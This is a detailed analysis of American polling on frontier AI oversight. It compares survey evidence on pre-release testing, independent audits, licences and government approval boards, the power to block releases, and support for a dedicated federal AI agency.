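Distrust of the Trump administration probably explains part of the low result. Compared with the testing bill, support was 16 points lower among Democrats, 13 among independents and seven among Republicans. Allowing for the size of each group, Democrats account for nearly half of the overall 12-point difference.

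The order of the questions may have made this worse. In the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, the question about government experts comes directly after one asking people's opinion of Trump. The question about the testing bill comes near the end, after many questions about the dangers of AI.

Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans too liked the government tests less than the bill. The question described an existing arrangement with the companies, not a new law. People who want a firm rule may have been unimpressed by cooperation that the companies could end. Others may have thought tests for cyberattacks and nuclear risks were too narrow.

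The opposing arguments are less likely to explain the difference in support. Critics of the government tests warned of slower development and too much influence over private technology companies. Opponents of the testing bill made much the same arguments, but support for the bill was 12 points higher.

In the YouGov poll, 88% wanted evaluations for national security purposes, so the 59% is not evidence that people think national security is a poor reason to test AI. In the Morning Consult poll, 76% of the 750 Republicans supported federal tests for national security risks before release, compared with 65% of Republicans in the institute's survey. Morning Consult told respondents that Trump was considering the plan and gave no argument against it, which probably raised support among Republicans.

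The survey also doesn't show that the public would rather have companies do the testing. The bill required safety tests but let the companies run them, and the survey doesn't show how much each feature affected people's answers. When the institute asked directly who should set safety standards and evaluate whether companies meet them, far more people chose the government than the companies.

### Who should do the testing

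Gallup has asked most directly who should test AI, in a 2025 survey of American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% thought independent experts should conduct safety tests and evaluations before release, while 48% thought the government should and 37% thought each company should.

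These figures add up to 157%, so many people chose more than one tester. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts (72%) and the government (48%), because those two shares add up to 120%. Someone who chose only the experts may not have objected to government tests. Independent experts are the most widely accepted testers, and the result is compatible with a system in which a company tests its model first and outsiders then repeat the work.

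People were more willing to let companies test their own models than to let them write their own rules. In the same survey, only 16% said each company should create its own rules, less than half the share who accepted company testing. The distinction is sensible, since a carmaker can run its own crash tests without deciding what counts as a pass.

The 72% figure is now over a year old. Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for the next edition in June 2026, but the summary in its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) focuses on AI use, trust and training and gives no new figure on who should do the testing.

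A more recent Verasight poll found 89% support for outside review before deployment, with similar support among Democrats (91%) and Republicans (87%). The question combined all three issues by asking about a compulsory review, done before release and by outsiders. Supporters might have accepted government reviewers just as readily, but the question didn't include that option.

On 12 June, six days before Verasight's interviews began, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to Third Way, the order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation. When Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% said the government, 14% said Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have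 an opinion.

Verasight reported this as Americans trusting the government twice as much as Anthropic. That is correct for the people who took a side, but most didn't. The result was also more partisan than support for outside review, with Republicans preferring the government by 38% to 9%. The question left out independent evaluators, although 89% of the same people had wanted them to review such models. The result therefore shows how people compared two sides with a stake in the outcome of a dispute, not whom they would choose to run a test.

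The ranking of government and companies also changes between surveys. In *AI Governance*, a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, 71% trusted independent experts, 61% trusted tech companies and 51% trusted federal agencies. Gallup and Verasight found government ahead of companies. The difference may be because Fathom asked about trust in general rather than about a particular test. Independent experts came first in both surveys that included them.

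The question of who should test AI systems can combine two questions, because the organisation that designs a test doesn't have to run it. A July 2026 survey of political battlegrounds found overwhelming support for a government-designed test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. A law could have federal scientists write such a test and independent laboratories run it. Some people who seem to disagree about who should do the testing could all support that law.

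### What pollsters mean by an audit

Polls on audits describe different audits from the ones in the law. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked its Republican sample about requiring advanced AI companies to undergo outside audits, which would check that their systems are secure and free of major national security risks. In that sample, 85% supported the requirement (50% strongly), 7% opposed it, and 8% were unsure.

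The audits in Illinois will check whether a developer has complied with its own published safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains. The 85% supported a different kind of audit, which would examine the risks from the model itself. If a company's framework promises only a weak test of whether its model helps with bioweapons, and the company runs that test as promised, it could pass a compliance audit with a dangerous model, though it should fail an audit of the model's risks.

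Verasight's proposal, like the one in the Republican poll, would have evaluators review the AI system, not the company's records or the conduct of its staff. A poll on the Illinois law would have to explain that the company writes the plan and the auditor checks whether the company followed it. Some people might find that less reassuring, while others might prefer it because it would leave technical decisions to the developer.

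In *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the technology trade association NetChoice calls the Illinois law's audit requirement critically flawed, arguing that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight". Neither Verasight nor Americans for Responsible Innovation mentioned this difficulty, so their results don't show how many people would still want audits after hearing about it.

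In July 2026 the Massachusetts senate was about to debate a bill to create a commission on AI safety. The commission would consider, among other issues, whether to hire third-party auditors to verify that developers follow their safety protocols. The Boston public broadcaster GBH reported a poll in which three-quarters of voters favoured regulations that would create this commission, but this is not direct evidence of support for auditors.

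MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), which gives the full question wording, found that 75% of registered voters in Massachusetts supported a package of duties for the largest AI companies, 13% opposed it, and 12% didn't know or wouldn't answer. The package would require the companies to publish safety plans, assess the risk of catastrophes, tell the attorney general about serious incidents and pay penalties if they didn't comply. Voters were not asked about the commission or auditors. The firm interviewed 1,264 voters by phone, text message and online between 23 June and 1 July, drawing the sample from the state voter file. The margin of error was 3.7 points. Anthropic, which supports state laws of this kind, paid for the poll.

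In the poll, 70% strongly supported and 15% somewhat supported requiring big AI companies to check regularly whether their systems could cause very serious harm, such as cyberattacks or mass casualties. The figures were the same for requiring companies to check whether safety steps are working. Since the companies would do the checking in both cases, this is evidence of support for compulsory self-testing, in a state where Democrats outnumber Republicans, but not for outside audits.

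Answers to another question in the survey suggest that support depends a lot on the words "government" and "interference". When voters chose between government oversight of companies whose models create serious risks and companies ensuring their own models' safety "without government interference", 59% chose oversight, 23% chose the companies and 18% gave no answer. At least about a quarter of the sample must therefore have supported a state requirement to check for mass harm without choosing government oversight. Those people may dislike officials supervising companies but still want a law requiring companies to be careful.

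### Audits after release, and who pays for them

Testing before release can't find every problem, because users discover new ways around a model's safeguards and developers update models after release. The Illinois law therefore requires annual audits. Public support for repeated audits is largely unmeasured. Verasight's question covers only reviews before deployment, and the audit question in the Republican poll doesn't specify timing or frequency. The Massachusetts question about regular checks comes closest, since regular checks would presumably continue after release, but the companies would do the checks themselves.

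Fathom's contractor surveyed 2,036 people online from 29 January to 4 February 2026, and 90% of them said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before use, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. But respondents were split between required verification before launch and faster release with ongoing monitoring. Many people who say they want checks before release would apparently accept checks afterwards if products arrived sooner.

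This is only indirect evidence on frontier models, because the question was about children's products and people had to choose between early and later checks, when a law could require both. A parent might want a toy company to test a talking doll before selling it and also want someone to review children's conversations with it afterward.

The published questionnaires of Verasight, the AI Policy Institute, MassINC Polling Group and Americans for Responsible Innovation contain no question about who should choose or pay an auditor. The Illinois act requires developers to hire the independent third-party auditor themselves, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. The companies that signed the White House accord in September also agreed to hire their own auditors.

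An auditor that depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. People who hear "independent" in a poll may assume that the state picks the auditor, or that the company can't dismiss it after a bad report. If the government did the work instead, taxpayers would probably pay much more than they do now. The federal office that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too small to assess models reliably and systematically. A poll that briefly described both company-hired auditors and government auditors would be more useful to a legislator than another poll on whether audits are a good idea.

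The closest evidence concerns a model that Fathom itself promotes. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, the government authorises a market of expert bodies, and companies can choose whether to have one of them verify their systems. The public liked the framework by 67% to 17%. People gave their impression of the whole framework, so the result doesn't show whether they liked the company's freedom to choose or overlooked it. Because the scheme is voluntary, the result also doesn't show support for mandatory audits.

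### How many people are unsure

Verasight found 89% support for independent review, which it describes as "near-consensus". Support looks further from consensus in polls that let respondents choose not to take a side.

| Poll and proposal | Support | Against | Not sure, neutral or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, outside review before deployment | 89% | 11% | Not offered |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, third-party audits (Republicans) | 85% | 7% | 8% |
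| Institute for Family Studies, White House vetting | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, federal security tests (Republicans) | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| MassINC Polling Group, state safety package (Massachusetts) | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, testing bill | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, required over voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| AI Policy Institute, tests by government experts | 59% | 23% | 18% |

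When people could decline to take a side, between 8% and 18% did so, and no proposal reached 89% support. Those responses were enough to rule out near-unanimity in most of these polls but too few to overturn the majority in any of them. Even if every unsure person were opposed, the testing bill would have a majority of 71% to 29%, and tests by government experts would have one of 59% to 41%. Six of the eight proposals have a supermajority, although two of those six results cover only Republicans and one covers only Massachusetts.

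Some majorities are smaller mainly because more people were opposed, not because more were unsure. White House vetting and the testing bill left similar shares in the middle (14% and 16%), but 4% opposed the vetting and 13% opposed the bill. The AI Policy Institute had given people an argument against the bill, and some who agreed with it might have supported a proposal presented without one. The polls also differ in other ways, including whether the middle option was "neutral" or "not sure". A neutral person may understand a proposal but not care about it.

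The share of people who answer "not sure" also understates how many are new to the subject. In Massachusetts, 81% of respondents had heard not very much or nothing at all about the state's efforts to write safety rules for powerful AI, yet only 12% gave no opinion on the package. Most of its supporters were reacting to a description they had just read or heard. Their answers can still reflect a firm belief, such as that companies should check dangerous products before selling them, but are less likely to reflect a view on how this particular package should work.

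Strong support varies much less than total support in the polls that measured it, even though the proposals and populations differed. It was 53% for outside review in the Verasight poll, 51% for the Massachusetts package, and, in one sample of Republicans, 50% for third-party audits and 47% for federal security tests. All four questions left out the case against the proposal, so some of this strong support could weaken in a real debate.

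## Licences and government approval of new models

A law that requires safety tests can still let the company decide what to do about the results. If OpenAI tested a model, found that it gave novices some help with making a pathogen and judged its own safeguards good enough, it could release the model. Under a permit system, the government would have to approve the release first.

### How a permit system would work

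Lawmakers would set a threshold, such as an amount of computing used in training, above which a developer needs permission to release a model. The developer would apply before release and submit evidence, including test results and a description of its safeguards. It might also have to let officials run their own tests on the model. Officials could then approve the model, approve it with conditions, such as release only to vetted customers, or refuse. They could withdraw approval later, for example if users found a way around the safeguards.

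Under a licensing system, officials judge the company as well as the model. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes proposals under which only organisations that meet strict safety, security and transparency requirements could run the most capable models. Some versions include monitoring like that of nuclear facilities. Losing a licence could stop a company from running any of its frontier models, a much harsher penalty than being refused approval for one model.

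OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals in June 2026 that differ mainly on whether the government could block a model's release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI's plan would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but the center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, modelled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail testing. A poll question about mandatory testing would not distinguish between the two plans.

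The power to refuse approval also makes vague standards a bigger problem. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan never defines "severe risk" and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. Vague standards lead to unclear reports if the center can only publish its findings, but if it can refuse approval, they could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market or let a dangerous one through.

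Approval at release also comes too late for some risks, because developers use their models internally first. Dave Kasten, quoted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it. A permit tied to release would not have covered that month.

### Polls on licences and approval boards

Few pollsters have asked about licences by name. One that did is the AI Policy Institute, whose *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes, international standards* reports a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023. In that survey, 64% supported and 13% opposed a proposal to require a licence for any organisation producing advanced models, a safety evaluation of every advanced model, and audits by independent experts.

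The 64% support for the package doesn't show that 64% wanted licences, because someone who wanted audits but not licences had to accept or reject the whole package. In the same survey, 65% supported and 11% opposed requiring advanced models to be shown to be safe before release. That rule involved no licence and was about as popular as the package, so the word "licence" doesn't seem to have put many people off.

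The AI Policy Institute's release *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that, of 1,481 voters surveyed from 1 to 5 June 2024, 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, and "only 24%" preferred companies to regulate themselves. These figures add up to 104%, so they can't be the shares of people who each picked one of the four approaches on offer. The institute may have asked people to compare the approaches in pairs, as it did in 2026, and taken the two numbers from different pairs. Without knowing which question produced each number, it isn't safe for a legislator to cite the 80% as the share who preferred approval to self-regulation.

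The AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll is clearer. The institute surveyed 1,228 people online from 19 to 21 January for Transformer, a publication about AI policy, with a margin of error of 3.5 points (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% chose mandatory safety and security standards together with approval by a government board before release. The board would certify that the company had properly accounted for extreme risks. Support for this option was 74% among both Democrats and Republicans. Only 7% of respondents chose no regulation, and 20% were unsure.

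The only alternative offered was no regulation, which few people favour. The institute's June 2026 survey included a similar choice without the board, and 78% chose mandatory standards while 8% chose no regulation. If the board had put off many people, support should have been much higher without it. The five-point difference could be due to chance in samples of this size, and the surveys were 17 months apart. An approval board therefore seems to reduce support only slightly when the only other option is no regulation. It might reduce support more if people could choose the same standards without a board.

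### The comparison with new drugs

More often, pollsters describe approval by comparing it with the rules for medicines. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company must supply the evidence. The comparison quickly describes a demanding system to people who know how drug approval works, but their answers may also reflect their feelings about the FDA and drug companies.

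Monmouth University (2023) interviewed a random sample of 805 adults by phone from 26 to 30 January 2023. It found that 55% favoured having a federal agency regulate AI much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices, while 41% were opposed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a very similar question to 2,444 adults online in April 2023 and estimated that 70% of the public were in favour, 21% were opposed and 9% didn't know.

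Opposition had apparently halved in three months. Some of the drop may be real, since technology leaders had published an open letter in between calling for a pause in some AI research. The methods also differed. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, while Rethink Priorities recruited from Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and adjusted the results statistically to match the population. The "don't know" answers can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 9% who gave that answer had been opposed, opposition would have reached only 30%.

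The parties were much further apart in Monmouth's poll than in later ones. It found 70% support among Democrats and 36% among Republicans, while the AI Policy Institute's drug comparison in June 2026 found 76% and 64%. Republicans may be more comfortable with federal power under a Republican president, but partisanship alone would have made Democrats less favourable in 2026, and their support was slightly higher. Age differences also changed. In 2023 support was 76% among adults under 35 and just under half among older people, but in the institute's survey voters under 35 were less supportive of required review than average.

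In that survey, 68% preferred a safety review, 20% preferred light-touch oversight, and 12% were not sure. The AI Policy Institute described light-touch oversight as relying mostly on companies' own tests and stepping in "mainly after problems occur", which may have made it sound careless. The drug comparison appeared only in the introduction, as something officials had suggested. The review option included a formal process before a model could be widely released, but not the possibility that the government might refuse approval.

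The comparison with drugs may not have made much difference. When the institute asked the same people about a formal safety review without mentioning drugs, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. Both questions warned about red tape and slower innovation.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports an earlier survey that used a similar comparison. The survey of 2,000 adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, found that 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and about as many wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The survey's wording stresses testing, so a person could agree with it and still want the company to make the final decision.

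### The power to block a release

Verasight asked about refusal most directly in its June 2026 survey. It reported that 80% of respondents would let federal officials stop a company from releasing an AI system "found to pose a risk", including 45% who strongly supported this. (The full results show 81% because of rounding.) Support was similar among Democrats (83%) and Republicans (80%).

In the same list of questions, 89% supported review by independent evaluators before deployment. The nine-point difference is a useful estimate of how much support a measure loses when it includes a power to block models, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. However, part of the difference may reflect distrust of the federal government, since the blocking question involved it rather than independent evaluators.

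| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Unsure | What people read or heard about refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January 2023 | Agency like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% | Only the drug comparison |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Agency like the FDA | 70% | 21% | 9% | Only the drug comparison |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Licences, evaluations and audits | 64% | 13% | Not reported | Developers need a licence |
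| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Standards and an approval board | 73% | 7% | 20% | A board must approve each release |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Formal review before release | 68% | 20% | 12% | Only the drug comparison |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Federal power to block | 80% | 20% | Not offered | Government may block a risky system |

Four of the six proposals have supermajority support, but the most popular, Verasight's, isn't a permit system. It would let a company release a model unless the government found a risk, while a permit system would bar release until the government approved the model. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, which could happen often with a risk like loss of control that nobody knows how to measure. The company could then release the model under Verasight's proposal but not under a strict permit system.

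Some survey questions put the burden of proof on developers. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. But the statement came with no opposing argument and did not specify who would judge whether a company had demonstrated control. If companies judged this themselves, the rule would be much weaker than a permit requirement.

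### From 80% to 49%

Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Only 49% chose the government, while 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were again about equally likely to choose the government, so people who belong to neither party must have been less likely to do so.

Because support fell by 31 points, at least 31% of the sample must have supported the power to block but not given the government the final say. Only 16% chose the companies, so at least 15% must have supported blocking and then answered "not sure". The drop therefore doesn't mean that people prefer the companies' judgement.

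Much of the drop may come from that extra answer, which the blocking question didn't offer. Among people who took a side on the final say, about 75% chose the government, not far below 80%. The age groups in the Verasight results fit this explanation. Among people under 30, 58% chose the government, compared with 44% of those aged 50 to 64, but in both groups about three quarters of those who took a side chose it. The older group was far more likely to be unsure (42% against 22%).

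But "not sure" can also be a sensible answer to a harder question. The blocking question assumes that someone has already found a risk, so respondents only have to decide what should follow. In a dispute, the government may say a model is dangerous while the company says its safeguards work, and either could be wrong. Someone who wants dangerous models blocked but doubts that officials can identify them could support the first proposal and hesitate over the second. A 2024 AI Policy Institute poll made the same assumption as the blocking question. TIME reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible, where the careful approach would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use.

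The two Verasight questions also differed in other ways. The option favouring companies included a reason, that they understand the technology better than regulators, but the option favouring the government did not. The final-say question also covered every kind of safety dispute, and it came right after a question about the government's dispute with Anthropic over a particular model.

For a legislator writing a licensing bill, the 49% figure is probably the better guide to difficult cases. If everyone agreed that a model was too dangerous, the company might well hold it back without an order, so the power to refuse matters most when the company disagrees. In that case, the government had about three times as much support as the companies, but not quite a majority.

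### Would permits protect the largest companies?

A common objection to permits is that they favour large companies. If an application cost $20 million in tests, staff and legal fees, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. A delay of several months may also put the smaller company out of business while only inconveniencing the larger one. Khan makes a related criticism of the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan, which she calls a "tollbooth" for any startup trying to reach the frontier. Permits would add the risk that a startup pays for an application and is then refused.

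Large developers might also influence the standards. Regulators need technical help to keep their tests up to date, and the companies with the most expertise are the ones they regulate. Khan warns that a body that revises its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party.

A high threshold would partly address this objection. New York already limits its heaviest duties to developers above a revenue threshold, and a permit law could do the same. Khan counts only about five frontier labs now, so few startups would need a permit soon. Regulators would also mainly refuse permits to large companies, since they build the most capable models. But a startup that grew past a revenue threshold would still face the cost, and Khan argues that the effect on competition depends on where the threshold is and who pays for compliance.

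None of the polls in the table presented this objection to respondents. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 questions included warnings about red tape, slower innovation and government control, but not about protecting large companies from competition. The closest test is the jointly written 2024 question about SB 1047, which included the argument that the bill would concentrate power in the industry; 62% of respondents still supported the bill. But the bill would not have required permits, and the question combined the argument with a warning about open-source AI.

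In a Verasight survey, 43% of respondents said the regulations that AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to benefit the companies, in ways that "favor established players and block competition". Only 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally and 33% were unsure.

People seem to have been more trusting three years earlier. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that in September 2023, 68% of 1,118 voters thought companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. That question apparently offered only two answers, which could have inflated the 68%. But even if everyone in Verasight's survey who was unsure or saw both motives had chosen the public interest, the share choosing it would have been 57%.

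Some people were suspicious of the companies but still supported government power over them. In Verasight's sample, 43% thought the companies' proposals were self-serving and 80% supported the power to block, so at least 23% must have held both views. These people might turn against permits if they heard that permits protect large companies, or they might want the government to write the rules without the companies' help.

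## A dedicated AI agency and trust in regulators

A person can want strict rules for AI developers and still see no need for a new agency. A permit system needs an office to run it, but Congress could give that work to an existing agency. Congress could also require tests or incident reports and leave enforcement to prosecutors and the courts.

### Support for a new agency

*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), by the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, is the largest survey on this subject. The group surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts between 27 May and 25 June, and 2,509 adults nationwide in February, all from opt-in panels. It asked respondents about a proposed new federal agency that would monitor new AI programs, try to anticipate problems, define best practices, recommend policies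 and enforce regulation.

Nationally, 80% were in favour, including 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Support in the states and districts ranged from 75% to 83%, and Republican support was at least 66% in all of them. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the national survey but up to 7.6 points for the smaller local samples, so the differences between places mean little.

The group asked about proposals that majorities of both parties had favoured in earlier surveys, so it was likely to find agreement between the parties again. In the group's own earlier surveys, people had read a briefing and arguments on both sides before answering, which is some evidence that support for a dedicated agency can survive objections.

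The agency in the question would oversee all kinds of AI programs. In the same survey, 78% nationally supported a government-designed test for programs that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or pay a health insurance claim. Some supporters of the agency may have imagined an office that protects job applicants from biased software rather than one that checks frontier models for bioweapons risks.

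A second poll, conducted for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and published in early October, found slightly less support. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The center's regular poll surveys more than 2,000 registered voters online each month, according to HarrisX's *Our Partnerships*. The word "bipartisan" may have attracted some of the 74%, because voters like cooperation between the parties. In the November edition, 79% said Trump should try to work with Democrats.

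In its June survey of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute asked about a smaller step, authorising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by law. The center exists only by executive action, so a future administration could close or weaken it. After reading this and an argument from each side, 64% supported authorisation, 17% opposed it and 20% were not sure. Authorisation would make the center more secure but wouldn't by itself make it a regulator, because the center tests models by agreement with the companies.

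Support for authorising the center was almost equal among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (66%). In the same survey, only 56% of Democrats supported tests by government experts, although the center does much the same work. Republican support was about the same on both questions. The question about the center stressed stability across administrations, which probably appealed to Democrats who didn't want Trump's officials in charge of testing. Independents were the least certain about the center, with 57% in favour and 29% not sure.

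### Who should make the rules

The government's lead is much less consistent when pollsters ask who should be responsible for AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that a December 2025 Fox News poll found little agreement on who should regulate it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file and surveyed from 15 to 18 May 2026. In that poll, 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% thought the federal government should and 39% thought state governments should.

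The industry's three-point lead over the federal government could easily be due to chance. The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous, since a voter could hold OpenAI responsible for making its models safe and still want the government to check them.

Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's 2025 survey, 54% of adults wanted the government to create rules for AI companies, 53% wanted the companies to create a shared set of rules, and 16% wanted each company to create its own. People could give more than one answer. Since 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, at least 43% must have wanted rules without choosing the government to write them.

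The AI Policy Institute found a much clearer preference for government when it made people choose between two options. The federal government could set safety standards and evaluate whether companies met them, or companies could develop their own standards and evaluate themselves. Respondents preferred the government option by 62% to 24%, with support from 67% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 57% of independents.

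| Poll | How people answered | Government | Companies | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara for Fox News, May 2026 | Rated each body separately | Federal 51%, states 39% | 54% | Not reported |
| Vigers and Lall for Gallup, 2025 | Could choose several | 54% | Together 53%, each alone 16% | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Chose one of two | 62% | Each alone 24% | Not sure 14% |
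| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Picked the three they trusted most | New federal agency 33% | 21% | Independent experts 48%, international body 21%, none 17% |

A forced choice between two bodies shows which one people prefer, but it can hide that many would accept either, which a question allowing several answers would show. The institute also asked people to choose between the government and companies that each write their own standards, an option only 16% had wanted in Gallup's survey. It didn't offer shared industry rules, which were about as popular as government rules.

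The same opinions could produce both results. Suppose that out of 100 people, 34 would accept only government rules, 33 only shared industry rules, 20 either and 13 neither. A question allowing several answers would find 54 people in favor of government rules and 53 in favor of industry rules, the same percentages Gallup found.

Now suppose the same 100 people have to choose between the government and each company on its own. The 54 who accept government rules choose the government. The 33 who wanted shared industry rules no longer have that option, so perhaps eight choose the government, 20 choose the companies and five are unsure. If four of the remaining 13 choose the companies and nine are unsure, the totals are 62 for the government, 24 for the companies and 14 unsure. These totals match the institute's result, even though nobody has changed their mind.

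The forced-choice question is the better guide for a legislator deciding whether to leave standards to each company, and respondents to it favoured the government. Gallup's result is more useful for designing a mixed system, such as one in which companies draft a shared standard and an agency approves and enforces it. About half the public supports each part of that system, though Gallup did not ask about the combination.

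### Trust in independent experts

In its October survey, Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both government and the industry ranked first, at 48%, compared with 33% for a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Seventeen percent trusted none of the bodies on the list.

The 33% measures something different from the 80% who wanted a new agency in the University of Maryland survey, since a person can support creating an agency and still trust other bodies more. The 33% is better evidence of how much confidence a new agency would start with than of how many people would vote for one.

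Independent experts can't fine a company or order it to withdraw a model unless a law gives them that power. If it does, someone has to appoint the experts, pay them and hear appeals against their decisions, and the arrangement starts to look like an agency. Survey respondents who choose experts may want them to run a dedicated AI agency, advise it or replace it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This is strong evidence that people don't want the companies to set their own standards, but weaker evidence that they favor any particular body to write them, since a body could be independent of the companies and still answer to the White House.

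*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him a top target, commissioned the survey of 1,502 registered voters in September through his new organisation. The public would have to act through Congress, state legislatures or an agency, and agreement with the statement also doesn't show which one voters prefer.

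### Partnerships and international bodies

Sargent and colleagues at the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, offering them a wider choice of institutions. They published the results in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten.

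The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". More people chose "none of the above" than any single institution. Among those who chose one of the other six options, more than half picked a public-private or multinational partnership.

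Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some people probably meant that, but others may have considered all the choices and trusted none of them, as 17% did in the Navigator survey. People with no opinion might come to accept a new agency once they knew more about it, while those who trusted none of the choices would be harder to persuade.

The researchers also estimated how people's other views affected their choice, using "none of the above" as the baseline and controlling for age, income and sex. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23% (e^0.208) and the US government by about 12% (e^0.111), and lowered their odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government or private firms, but had no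 clear effect on support for either kind of partnership.

People who care most about oversight therefore lean towards international bodies, but the study is only indirect evidence on who should regulate AI, because running an AI system is different from regulating it. Someone could trust a partnership between the government and several companies to run a powerful AI system and still want a separate public agency to supervise it. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they thought people would find it easier than an abstract question about governance. That was a reasonable aim, but the wording makes the answers less useful for designing a regulator.

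Other surveys find that support for international action depends on the proposal. The Program for Public Consultation found that 77% of Americans wanted the United States to work with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents read that agreements on shared safety standards could give foreign governments influence over American companies. Of these respondents, 55% supported working with other countries on such standards and 26% opposed it, the lowest support among the survey's eight support-or-oppose items. In the May Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently.

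### Wanting a regulator and distrusting the government

Americans who want a federal AI agency would be giving power to a government that many of them distrust. AP-NORC (2026), in a study with the data organisation USAFacts, found that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies. The share who trust federal information about health care a great deal or quite a bit fell from 26% in 2024 to 16%. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll that found little confidence in either party to manage AI.

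In HarrisX's November results, 76% of voters said corruption was high among office holders in Washington. If opinion on corruption was similar when 74% wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, at least half of voters held both views (74 plus 76, minus 100).

People can distrust the government and still support a dedicated AI agency, depending on why they distrust it. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire. People who think politicians are neglecting a danger have a good reason to want an agency dedicated to it, while people who fear that officials will abuse their power have a reason to oppose one. A general question about trust in government doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

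Voters may also see an agency as a way to take decisions away from politicians they distrust. In the University of Maryland surveys, people estimated that only 35% of elected federal officials' decisions match what most Americans would decide. An agency with specialist staff and members from both parties could seem preferable, even though elected officials would have to create it and approve its budget.

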